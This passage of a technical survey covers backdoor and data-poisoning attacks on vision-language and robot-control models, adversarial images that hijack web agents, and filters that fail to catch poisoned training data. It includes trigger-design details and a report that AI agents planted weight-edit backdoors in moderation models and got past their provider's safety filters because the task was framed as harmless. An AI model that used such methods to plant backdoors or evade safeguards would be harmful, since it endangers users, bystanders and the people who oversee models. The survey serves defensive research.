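|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 48.2% | 75.5% |

These averages combine very different results across sets of tasks. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task every time on LIBERO-Object, but only 19.2% of the time on LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer and more varied. Increasing the poison rate to 10% raised the LIBERO-10 rate to 49.4%, so more poisoned demonstrations seem to help the attack when the tasks have less in common.

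The researchers also tested the attack on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, with a blue cube as the trigger object. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When the cube was in view and the instruction contained the phrase, the attack was meant to make the arm pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in the rubbish can or, in a second poisoned model, on the plate. This worked 50% of the time. Without the trigger, the arm completed the normal task 60% of the time.

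### Failure and control are different achievements

BadVLA and BackdoorVLA both report an "attack success rate", but BadVLA's measures how often the robot fails, while BackdoorVLA's measures how often it does what the attacker chose. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a detector for such backdoors, illustrates both outcomes. When the instruction is to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, a robot with the BadVLA backdoor wanders away from the objects. A robot poisoned with GoBA picks up a "toxic box" and carries it off.

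*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GoBA, another attack that only requires poisoning the training data. Its trigger is a physical object alone, so nobody has to say a special phrase.

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do a chosen task, since almost any disturbance will cause a failure but the task requires every stage to succeed. If a robot has to approach, grasp, lift, release and place an object, and manages each stage 90% of the time, it completes all five only 59% of the time.

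Failure rates also need a baseline, because robots fail even without an attack. SpatialVLA with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed 19% of LIBERO-10 tasks when no trigger was present. Counting every failure as a successful attack would therefore give an attack success rate of 81% without the trigger.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the two outcomes separately. The simulated results below are for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, on LIBERO-Goal with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The last row is from a real robot arm running a different model, π0.5.

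| Attack | Instructed task failed | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GoBA | 94.2% | 35.6% |
| BackdoorVLA | 92.4% | 34.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 96.2% | 79.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack, real arm | 90.0% | 57.5% |

In similar tests, robots with any of these backdoors nearly always approached the trigger object. Most failures of GoBA and BackdoorVLA came later, while the robot was lifting, releasing or placing the object.

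Huang and colleagues improved the attacker's control of the robot by changing the training as well as the data. They first adjusted the trigger object's texture, size and position to increase the unpoisoned model's attention to it. Then they trained clean and poisoned demonstrations through separate LoRA adapters, which stopped the many clean examples from overwriting what the model learned from the few poisoned ones, and merged both adapters into the model's weights. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack.

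On the real arm, two poisoned demonstrations among about 200 per task were enough to implant the backdoor. When a blue cup was present, the arm failed its own task in 72 of 80 trials, and in 46 it put the cup on a white plate, as the attacker wanted. The arm also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so attributing every failure to the backdoor would overstate its effect. The 46 trials are stronger evidence of the attacker's control, because only the backdoor would lead the arm to put the cup on the plate.

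An attacker can also choose how a robot fails. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use hidden text triggers to produce a specified failure, such as grasping a fixed distance away from the object. They report that this works in simulation and on real robots. The owner might mistake the failure for poor calibration.

### FlowHijack: a cup turned upside down

A trigger can be the state of an object that already belongs in the scene, rather than an added object. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) used states such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. They also tried background details, including a white bag and a person in a plaid shirt.

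Their target, π0, doesn't write actions as tokens. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually moves them towards a suitable series of actions. In training, $A$ is the correct series, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions):

$$A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon.$$

The direction from noise to action is $A-\varepsilon$, and the model $v_\theta$ learns to predict it from the noisy actions and the observation $o$:

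$$\mathcal L_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb E\,\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o,\tau)-(A-\varepsilon)\|_2^2.$$

For triggered scenes, the attacker replaces $A$ with a malicious series $A^*$ and applies this loss only where $\tau$ is at most 0.4. The malicious series either holds the arm in one fixed pose or adds a small constant offset to the correct actions, so that the gripper just misses. Another loss term keeps the size of the predicted direction normal. In one test without this term, the arm's top speed was about three times the usual maximum. FlowHijack changes the loss and also poisons 10% of the data, or five demonstrations per task.

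An and colleagues say that a small early error grows as the model completes the path. That can't be the whole explanation. If only one series $A$ is correct, the ideal direction from any point $x$ is

$$\frac{A-x}{1-\tau},$$

which leads back to $A$ from wherever the early steps have ended. Intact later steps would correct the error. More likely, the poisoned training also changes the later steps, since no loss term teaches the model the correct direction when the trigger is present. The results fit this: the attack succeeded 24% of the time when the malicious loss covered only values of $\tau$ up to 0.1, 57% for values up to 0.2, and 100% for values up to 0.4.

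The attack counts as a success whenever the robot fails its task. With the inverted cup and the small offset, the robot failed 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, while normal performance fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. With the same cup, an adapted version of BadVLA caused failure only 11% of the time on LIBERO-Goal. A good vision encoder gives upright and inverted cups similar features, which probably makes the two hard to separate.

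The model learned to distinguish an inverted cup from an upright or fallen one. On LIBERO-Goal, it failed only about 10% of the time when the cup was upright or fallen. The inverted cup worked as a trigger in three positions and at half or double its normal size, though these tests did not vary the lighting.

An and colleagues also ran FlowHijack on a real Franka arm, but they describe individual cases instead of giving success rates. In one, a white bag in the background made the gripper hover beside an ink bottle and miss it.

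### Do robot models respond to words?

*FlowHijack* rejects text triggers because VLAs are "vision-dominant". In *AttackVLA*, however, the text trigger "\*magic\*" alone worked better than the object alone, just as text triggers usually work better than image patches in VLMs. The gap was largest for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, where the text trigger worked every time and the popcorn container worked 5.3% of the time.

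An and colleagues tested two wording changes on a clean π0, which had not been trained to react to them. When they added "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer, the robot still opened the drawer. When they removed "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", it still moved the bowl. The scene made the task fairly obvious in both cases. These results show that the model can ignore odd wording, but not that it would ignore a phrase repeatedly paired with different actions during tuning. TrapVLA's text triggers are further evidence that it can learn to respond to such a phrase.

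Their stronger objection is practical, since an attacker may be able to put a cup on the table but usually can't add "\*magic\*" to someone else's instruction. BackdoorVLA's two-part trigger has this weakness, so it suits an attacker who also gives the robot its instructions. A common word would avoid the problem, but ordinary users would then set the backdoor off by accident. *AttackVLA* successfully used one such word, "carefully", as a trigger for an attack that opens the gripper.

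Combining a phrase and an object in one trigger also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor needs both. *AttackVLA* trained separate models on the phrase, the object and the combination, but didn't report how a model trained on the combination responds to the phrase alone. In *BackdoorVLM*, the text alone activated most backdoors with two-part triggers.

### Triggers in the robot's own body

Robots also sense their own posture and contact with the ground. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) use a patch of small stones or low spikes as a trigger for a four-legged robot. The patch changes the pressure readings from the robot's feet. A planner based on Qwen3-VL receives these readings along with a map, and the backdoor makes it choose a destination near a cylinder that represents a person.

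The attacker changes only the data. The 124 poisoned examples, repeated six times, made up 30% of the final training set. Hundreds of other examples paired bumps, stumbles and collisions with normal responses, so that not every jolt would set off the attack. On stored test inputs, the planner chose the person in 61 of 80 cases with the patch, 6 of 80 with other jolts and 1 of 80 in normal walking. In some simulated runs the robot then walked towards the cylinder, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for these runs.

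*State Backdoor* (2026) instead uses a slight change in a robot arm's starting pose as its trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) extends this attack with a way to suppress it. When the pose trigger is present, ending an instruction with the word DISRUPT activates the backdoor, while ending it with RESTORE keeps the robot's behavior normal. One version also requires a checkerboard pattern in the image. The attacker poisons 20% of the demonstrations and does not change the training loss.

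On stored camera frames, SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, predicted the harmful action 63% to 71% of the time with DISRUPT and never with RESTORE. The attack was weaker in OpenVLA on LIBERO, at 24% to 50%. It is also less practical than using a cup on a table as the trigger, because the attacker needs access to the robot's internal data to feed the model the altered pose reading at every step, whatever the arm's real position, and to cover the camera image with the checkerboard. The demonstration on a physical robot followed a script and did not use a poisoned model.

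### Between a wrong output and an accident

A dangerous prediction causes an accident only if the rest of the machine carries it out and someone or something is in the way. In the driving systems that Ni and colleagues describe, a separate planning module converts the VLM's output into control signals. This module could reject "accelerate suddenly" when its own sensors detect a pedestrian. Whether it would depends on its design, and BadVLMDriver's 92% does not measure this. In the legged robot, other software similarly checks each destination and plans the path. However, if that software accepts a person as a destination, a collision-free path may still bring the robot uncomfortably close.

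A VLA outputs movements directly, so there is less between the model's output and the robot's action. Limits on speed, force and working area can still help, but a backdoor that makes the robot pick up the wrong object at normal speed would satisfy most of them. An and colleagues tested a filter that rejects a trajectory if it ends more than 10 cm from the task's goal. It cut the fixed-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 17.8%, but the small offset still caused failure 82.2% of the time.

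Even if a monitor notices something wrong, switching off the model may not be safe, because the robot could drop what it is holding. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) therefore counts physical incidents separately from the attack's success. In its tests with GoBA, a safety system takes over when the gripper first touches the trigger box, or shortly before it would release the box. The incidents include dropped objects, a lost grip, and bystander objects that move more than 5 cm or tilt more than 45 degrees. Ideally, the arm stays within 3 cm of where it was and keeps hold of the box.

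Triggers that are inseparable from the task's own objects are also hard for a monitor to detect. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defense that looks for a compact suspicious region in the camera image, treats them as a boundary case in which the robot should stop safely instead of trying to continue. FlowHijack's cup comes close to this case when the robot needs the cup for its task.

The consequences of an error also depend on what the robot is handling and who is nearby. Closing the gripper a few centimeters away from a toy apple wastes time, but the same error with a hot pan or near someone's hand could injure a person. The hardware tests used bowls, cups, pencils and fried chicken, so they show that a poisoned model can move a real arm wrongly, but they don't measure how often this would hurt anyone.

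## Poisoned training images compared with adversarial images at use

An attacker who can shift pixel values by 8/255 can leave the training data alone and alter the pictures given to a finished model, as VEAttack did to ruin captions. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images. They can look just like Shadowcast's poisons, and projected gradient descent can produce both.

### The same false answer by two methods

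Suppose the attacker wants a model to answer "Joe Biden" when it sees a photograph of Donald Trump. To attack at use, the attacker takes that photograph, $x$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the answer likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p_\theta(\text{“Joe Biden”}\mid x+\delta,\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The question $q$ and the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The next photograph of Trump needs its own search.

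With poisoning, the attacker changes $\theta$ rather than $x$ by slipping altered photographs of Biden into the tuning data, as in Shadowcast. Unaltered photographs of Trump can then produce the false answer, even ones taken years later.

If crafting a poison took as long as altering a photograph at use, crafting 50 poisons would take less time than altering photographs individually once the attacker wanted to affect more than 50 of them. Getting the poisons into someone's dataset is probably harder than crafting them.

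| | Poisoned training images | Adversarial images at use |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the model is trained | After the model is finished |
| Images to alter | A few dozen of Biden | Every photograph of Trump that should get the false answer |
| How long the effect lasts | Until someone repairs or replaces the model | As long as the altered image is part of the input |
| Who is affected | Anyone who asks about a photograph of Trump | Anyone whose model reads an altered photograph |
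| Access needed | A route into the tuning data, and a similar encoder | A route to the model's input, and the same or a similar model |
| Possible defenses | Checking data, changing the training, repairing the model | Cleaning each input, a more robust encoder, limits on an agent's actions |

A backdoor with an image trigger requires the attacker to act at both stages.

An adversarial image could also become a poison by accident. The altered photograph of Trump has features like Biden's, which makes it the reverse of a Shadowcast poison. If a developer collected it from the web as training data, with a caption correctly naming Trump, it would push the model towards calling Biden "Trump". One such picture would probably have little effect, since Shadowcast needed dozens of poisoned images.

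### From jailbreak pictures to web agents

Early work on VLMs focused on users who wanted forbidden answers. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, altered a picture of a panda to make MiniGPT-4, a 13-billion-parameter VLM, more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. The picture also made the model less likely to refuse requests on other subjects. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255 of its range, the success rate for requests about violence and crime rose from 50% to 80%.

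Qi and colleagues compare adversarial-image attacks to prompt tuning, in which developers adjust a frozen model's input instead of its parameters and can get much the same effect as fine-tuning. In this sense, an adversarial image works like a small amount of harmful tuning that lasts only while the image is in the conversation.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) considers victims who load an altered image without knowing it, for example on a website that an assistant is helping them browse. The images made a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA write a fixed sentence with a link to a malicious site, whatever the user asked. This worked 99% of the time with pixel changes limited to 8/255 and 94% at 4/255, but never at 2/255.

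Making the model answer as if a false claim were true was much harder than making it output a fixed sentence. An image meant to make LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome succeeded on 5% of test questions with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and on 40% with a limit of 32/255. Fixed sentences were also easier to produce with backdoors.

Recent attacks target agents that act on visual input. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single image on a web page, such as a product thumbnail, to make the agent click on the attacker's item. The item and its neighbors can change position each time the page loads, so their method, WebMirage, rearranges simulated pages while searching for an effective alteration. It also focuses on the output tokens that determine the browser command and ignores those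 in the agent's explanation.

WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average across 2,250 tasks and six VLMs, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. Both figures count an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. Han and colleagues had full access to the agent's code and its open model while preparing the images, but could not change the user's request or anything else on the page.

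### Do attacks at use spare ordinary users?

Xu and colleagues argue that poisoning is the more pervasive threat because it affects people who ask ordinary questions, while jailbreaks do not affect the vast majority of users. This is true of the panda picture, since the person who uploads it wants the harmful answer. But their comparison table applies the same point to all attacks at use on VLMs, even though it lists attacks at use on image classifiers as affecting everyday inputs. Adding a language model to a classifier doesn't remove that effect.

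An adversarial image can affect a user who uploads nothing and makes an ordinary request. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) assumes that a dishonest seller uploads an altered but accurate product photo to a trusted shop, and that a shopper then asks an agent to choose one of five products. The alteration changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and draws the model's attention to that photo and away from the others. Across four open models, the agents chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when the photo was unaltered.

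A user can also bring an altered picture into a chat without knowing it. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes an attacker who posts an altered, attractive photo of a landmark online, which a user downloads to ask where it is. The model answers correctly, but if the user later asks which stock to buy, it recommends GameStop. The picture stays in the model's input throughout the conversation, and the attack could still work after more than 25 unrelated turns. Schlarmann and Hein trained the perturbation so that the model answers normally on other subjects. The chosen topic therefore acts like a backdoor trigger, although the model's parameters never change.

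So the claim holds for jailbreaks but not for adversarial images in general. Poisoning can affect people whom an altered web image can't, such as someone who photographs a politician or a dashboard light with their own phone. Which attack harms more people depends on how many use the poisoned model and how many agents read the altered page. An altered product photo in a large online shop could affect more people than a poisoned model that few have downloaded.

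### Access and feedback

An attacker who alters images at the time of use can test them first. Seip and Hein point out that a seller can make several versions of a photo, try them on a local copy of the model, and upload the best one. A poisoner can test images on a model of their own, but has to choose the final images before the developer trains and can't adjust them afterwards.

The advantage shrinks if the local copy differs from the victim's model. Seip and Hein's photos worked about equally well on three of four fine-tuned versions of the models they were made for, but the success rate fell by 37 to 46 percentage points on the fourth. The photos had almost no effect on two small proprietary models. Models also differ in how easy they are to fool. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a targeted attack succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision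 and over 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, both small open models.

Attacks that change what a picture appears to show seem to transfer to closed models more easily. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows selected examples from the companies' ordinary browser interfaces, including a panda that three commercial models described as a dog.

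Bailey and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Attacks that change what an image appears to show work through its features, which different models may share, whereas the images Bailey and colleagues made hide instructions for a particular model. Those images never worked on a VLM that had not been used to make them. The evidence that attacks work on commercial models is therefore stronger for adversarial images than for poisoning.

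### Where a defense has to act

Checking the training data doesn't stop adversarial images, because they arrive after training. Once a model has learned Shadowcast's false association, cleaning users' photos doesn't help either, since those photos contain no perturbation to remove. Purification could help with both attacks, but it has to process the tuning images before training to counter poisoning, and every incoming image at use to counter adversarial images. At use, it can work fairly well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a shopping agent's accuracy at 85% on altered pages.

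Both attacks are hard to catch with filters that examine the model's behavior, because buying a shirt or naming a politician is harmless in itself. Asking the agent to reconsider its choice reduced the success rate of Seip and Hein's attack from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL, but barely changed it on GLM-4.6V. Three existing defenses for agents had limited effect against WebMirage, and defenses adapted to the attack helped only when they also made the agent substantially worse at ordinary tasks.

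### AnyDoor: a backdoor without training

AnyDoor imitates a backdoor by putting the same perturbation on every image. In Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, the model answers normally until a question contains the word "SUDO", and then produces a sentence about destroying the world. The attacker searches for a perturbation $\mathcal A$ that minimizes

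$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[w_1\,\mathcal L\big(M(\mathcal A(V_k),T(Q_k)),\,A^{\text{harm}}\big)+w_2\,\mathcal L\big(M(\mathcal A(V_k),Q_k),\,M(V_k,Q_k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the model, $V_k$ and $Q_k$ are a sample image and question, $T$ adds the trigger word, and $A^{\text{harm}}$ is the attacker's sentence. The first term pushes the model to answer with $A^{\text{harm}}$ when the question contains the trigger word. The second keeps other answers close to those for the unaltered image. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal by default.

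With 40 sample images, a six-pixel border of noise made LLaVA-1.5 produce the exact sentence for 89.5% of new VQAv2 images with the trigger. A perturbation of up to 32/255 spread over the whole image succeeded 52.5% of the time. These changes are much easier to see than Shadowcast's.

Lu and colleagues suggest sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera, which would add it to everything the robot sees. Anyone who could speak to the robot could then activate the backdoor. Removing the sticker would end the attack, whereas a poisoned model keeps its backdoor when someone installs it on another robot. But the attacker could change the trigger word or the harmful sentence by computing a new pattern for the sticker, without waiting for anyone to train a model.

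### TrojanMaxxing: a backdoor without poisoned data

An attacker can also put a backdoor into a finished model by editing its parameters. Earlier editing methods still relied on examples of the unwanted behavior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one that used 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts.

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, removed that requirement by giving the job to AI agents. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two Anthropic models, to edit open VLMs and design a matching image trigger that changes each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. The instructions prohibited training, gradients and automated search, but the agents could run the model on a small set of ordinary images and submit candidate edits to a scoring program.

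The trigger made three content-moderation models label as "Safe" 93–100% of the images they would otherwise flag. It made two models that read text in documents give the attacker's answer, "1337", in 78–100% of cases. The lowest rate was on long, narrow receipts, where the failed attempts gave a garbled "1337" instead of the correct answer. Scores on ordinary inputs changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five models had fewer than 5 billion parameters.

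The agents typically built a chain of small changes. Edited filters at the start of the vision encoder detect the trigger, and otherwise inactive neurons carry the signal to the language model. There, each of several neurons forces one token of the attacker's text. The contribution of neuron $k$ is

$$\phi(w_g^k\cdot h_t)\,(w_u^k\cdot h_t)\,w_d^k,$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal state as it writes token $t$. The first factor is close to zero unless the trigger is present, and the second is close to zero unless $t=k$. When both conditions hold, $w_d^k$ strongly favors the attacker's $k$-th token. On ShieldGemma 2, which only rates images, Mythos chose a simpler route. It made the vision encoder give any triggered picture the features of a blank gray one, which the unedited language model then rated as safe.

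Each successful attack on a moderation model took between 1 and 2.5 hours and cost less than $30 in model fees. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one attempt, perhaps because the researchers had described the task as harmless weight editing.

The attacker still has to add the trigger to every image at use. Someone trying to get their own pictures past a moderation filter can easily do this, but might not need a backdoor at all. Bailey and colleagues made an unedited LLaVA output a fixed sentence with the same perturbation budget, 4/255. The edit's main advantage is that it gives the attacker a trigger function that can be applied to new images without a separate search for each one.

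Clean training data therefore doesn't guarantee a clean model. The attacker could upload the edited version under a name resembling the original's, or tamper with a company's own copy. Storing the parameters at lower precision, which developers often do to save memory, doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. One edited ShieldGemma kept its backdoor at both precisions tested, while several other models lost theirs but also gave much worse answers to ordinary inputs. 4-bit storage removed the backdoor from one edited QwenGuard and left 98% of its ordinary ratings unchanged, but 8-bit storage ruined the same model.

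Dabholkar and colleagues had more success with an AI agent that inspected the parameters without running the model. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, mainly by finding unusually large, isolated changes and neurons tied to words such as "Safe". The test covered only backdoors made by this method, and the agents that planted them were not told to hide them from such an audit. A simpler check is to compare the downloaded file's checksum with the one the original developer published, since any edit to the file changes its checksum. This fails if an insider edited the model before the developer published the checksum.

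## Why image–text instruction data is hard to check

A poisoning attack is easiest to stop before training, when a developer only has to delete the poisoned examples, but finding them is hard. Xu and colleagues point out that someone checking data for a text-only model can spot poisoned examples by reading them. With images, the harmful part may be in the pixel values, which a reviewer can't check by reading.

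Shadowcast's captions accurately describe their images, so even a careful reviewer comparing the two would find no mismatch. Any faint texture in an image could just as well come from compression.

The poisoned captions are also repetitive, with dozens stressing the same name or the same claim about vitamins. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing examples, and harmless collections are repetitive too. A set of news photographs, for example, will contain many captions about the current president.

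### Checks that compare text with image

Automatic filters can read every example, but many of them test the same thing as the reviewer. One common filter uses CLIPScore, which *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced for rating captions without human-written captions to compare them with. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, $v$, and the caption into another, $c$. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the score as

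$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

A cosine similarity of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. The developer discards the pairs with the lowest scores.

VDC, short for Versatile Data Cleanser, replaces the single score with an interview about the picture. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, designed it for images with class labels. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes questions based on the label. For "airplane", one might be whether the object is designed for flying. A few general questions, such as a request for a brief description, come from templates.
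2. A VLM answers the questions by looking at the image.
3. The filter compares the answers with those the label implies, and removes the example if fewer than half of them match.

VDC detects poisoned images by looking for a mismatch between image and label. On two sets of ordinary photographs poisoned with backdoor triggers and false labels, it removed about 99.9% of the poisoned images and less than 3% of the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues state that it is therefore unsuitable for clean-label attacks, where the label matches the image.

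In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing their own filter, TraceGuard, with existing ones. For each filter, the table gives the poison recall (the share of poisoned examples it removed) and the clean false-positive rate (the share of clean examples it removed by mistake). Detect-CLIP, in the last column, works differently from the other two.

| Attack | Text in the poisoned examples | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP |
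|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | Truthful | 0% / 5.2% | 14% / 23.4% | 50% / 5.0% |
| MP-Nav | Truthful | 0% / 5.1% | 0% / 23.4% | 10% / 2.7% |
| CBV | Original caption | 7.6% / 4.9% | 8.0% / 10.6% | 12.8% / 4.9% |
| TokenSwap | Subject and object swapped | 6.3% / 3.9% | 18.9% / 15.8% | 5.1% / 7.1% |
| VL-Trojan | False | 96.6% / 4.6% | 86.2% / 16.2% | 8.6% / 4.9% |

VDC did worse than chance on Shadowcast and MP-Nav. Discarding 23.4% of the data at random would have removed about 23.4% of the poisons, which is more than VDC removed. The high false-positive rate probably comes from using VDC on long descriptions. A long description contains many claims about a picture, compared with one in a class label, and the VLM that answers VDC's questions can get any of them wrong.

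CLIPScore caught none of the Shadowcast poisons, even though the typical poison matched its caption somewhat less well than the typical clean pair did. Clean collections contain many loose or clumsy captions, and the pairs with those captions scored lowest. To catch the poisons with this score, a developer would have to discard a large part of the clean data as well.

The VL-Trojan row shows that both filters can detect a plainly false description. But both missed most of TokenSwap's captions, which mention the right things but state the wrong relation between them. The filters therefore depend on the text being obviously wrong, and a careful attacker can avoid obvious errors.

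The automated checks CLIPScore and VDC are also public, so an attacker can run them on a batch of candidate poisons and submit only those that pass.

### Looking for unusual neighbors

Detect-CLIP ignores the question of whether the text fits. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, train a CLIP model on the suspect data and then look for images whose features lie in sparsely populated regions. One of their measures compares the surroundings of an image $q$ with those of its $k$ nearest neighbors:

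$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, and $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of $q$'s neighbors. If $d_k$ is 0.8 for a suspect image and 0.4 for each of its neighbors, the score is 2, and the image is probably an outlier.

CLIP learns to place images with the same trigger close together and far from everything else, and the method exploits this. The filter examines random batches of 1,024 images. At a poison rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned image. That image is almost always the only one in its batch, so its nearest neighbors are far away.

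On a web dataset with a visible patch as the trigger, the filter ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one more than 99% of the time. The filter was less reliable when the attacker added the patch only to images whose captions already contained the target word, so that the text was truthful. The rate then fell to 97% with one type of image encoder and 71% with another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

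Shadowcast's poisoned examples share no trigger that would distinguish them from clean ones. Their features resemble those of photographs of a real person, so their neighbors in feature space may well be ordinary examples. This probably explains why Detect-CLIP removed only half of them.

Li and colleagues found that removing half with Detect-CLIP did not lower the attack's success rate when they trained on the remaining data. CLIPScore and VDC reduced it by less than a percentage point. On MP-Nav, CLIPScore filtering lowered the success rate by 12.7 points although it removed no poisons, so the drop must have come from the loss of clean examples or from variation between training runs.

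Li and colleagues say these failures have a common cause. Each filter checks whether a single example is suspicious, but the attack depends on what the model learns from many examples together, so no single example has to look strange. Even Detect-CLIP, which takes other examples into account, uses them only to check whether one image is out of place.

### Reading a random sample

A developer with no time to read everything might read 200 random examples. If $m$ of the $N$ examples are poisoned, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is

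$$\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\approx\left(1-\frac nN\right)^m.$$

In Shadowcast's experiments, 50 poisons among 3,550 examples were enough for a strong effect. A random sample of 200 of those examples would contain none of the poisons about 5% of the time. If the 50 poisons were in a set of 665,000 examples, the size of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them 98.5% of the time.

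The developer would have to read about 5.8% of the data, however large the set, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. That means about 206 examples in the small set and 38,700 in the large one. At ten seconds each, reading the 38,700 examples would take 107 hours.

All of this assumes that a reviewer who sees a poison will recognize it. If the reviewer recognizes only a fraction $r$ of the poisons in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about

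$$\left(1-\frac{rn}{N}\right)^m.$$

If $r$ is 10%, a sample of 200 from the small set would miss the poison about 75% of the time instead of 5%. For clean-label poisons, $r$ may be close to zero, so a larger sample would hardly help. Sampling is more useful against dirty-label poisons, such as a photograph of a bird paired with a refusal.

The comparison between the two sets also assumes that 50 poisons would still work among 665,000 examples, which Xu and colleagues did not test. If the attack requires a constant share of the data, the attacker would have to add about 9,500 poisons to the larger set. A sample of 200 would then contain about three on average and have only about a 6% chance of containing none, much as in the small set. If the attack requires a constant number of poisons, they become harder to find as the dataset grows.

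Evidence from text models suggests that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed share of the training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more data. If 250 of 665,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 200 would include none of them 93% of the time.

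But those backdoors had a trigger, and clean text rarely contradicts a rare trigger. Correctly captioned pictures of Trump do counteract Shadowcast. A larger dataset probably contains more of them, so the attacker may need more poisoned examples.

### Mixtures of mixtures

Developers who can't judge an example by eye could consider its source instead. They might trust photographs from one archive and examine those from an anonymous contributor more closely. This is difficult with large instruction mixtures because they combine many collections, some of which are already mixtures.

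FineVision, which Hugging Face released in 2025, illustrates the scale of this data, with about 24 million examples from more than 200 public sources. Its developers converted most of the material automatically. Reviewers then checked the conversions and inspected samples of the output for faithfulness to the original annotations, formatting, diversity and safety. The developers also removed duplicates and examples that overlapped with 66 public benchmarks.

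These checks guard against broken formatting and inflated test scores, but none would flag a truthful caption on a slightly altered photograph. Converting the data faithfully preserves any poisoned examples in it. Removing duplicates wouldn't help either, since each of Shadowcast's poisons has a different photograph and its own caption.

LLaVA-OneVision-2's instruction data, which includes FineVision, has about 46 million examples. If 50 of them were poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 2.7 million randomly chosen examples to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one poison. A developer at this stage also has to rely on other teams' checks, which may have been looking for different problems.

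A reviewer also can't treat fluent, slightly generic prose as a warning sign, because language models wrote both the responses in the first LLaVA dataset and Shadowcast's captions.

CC3M, a widely used 2018 dataset of web images and captions, contains many similar pictures with the identical caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The repetition went unnoticed for years. Huang and colleagues counted 798 appearances, about 0.03% of the dataset, and suspected that they had created a backdoor by accident, since there is no sign that anyone planted the pictures. They recovered a trigger pattern from a CLIP model they had trained on CC3M, and adding it to other pictures made the model misclassify them 92% of the time. The same procedure worked 99% of the time on a publicly released model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind.

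### Images that change after the check

When a dataset lists only web addresses and captions, an address may serve a harmless photograph when the maintainer checks it and a different one later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

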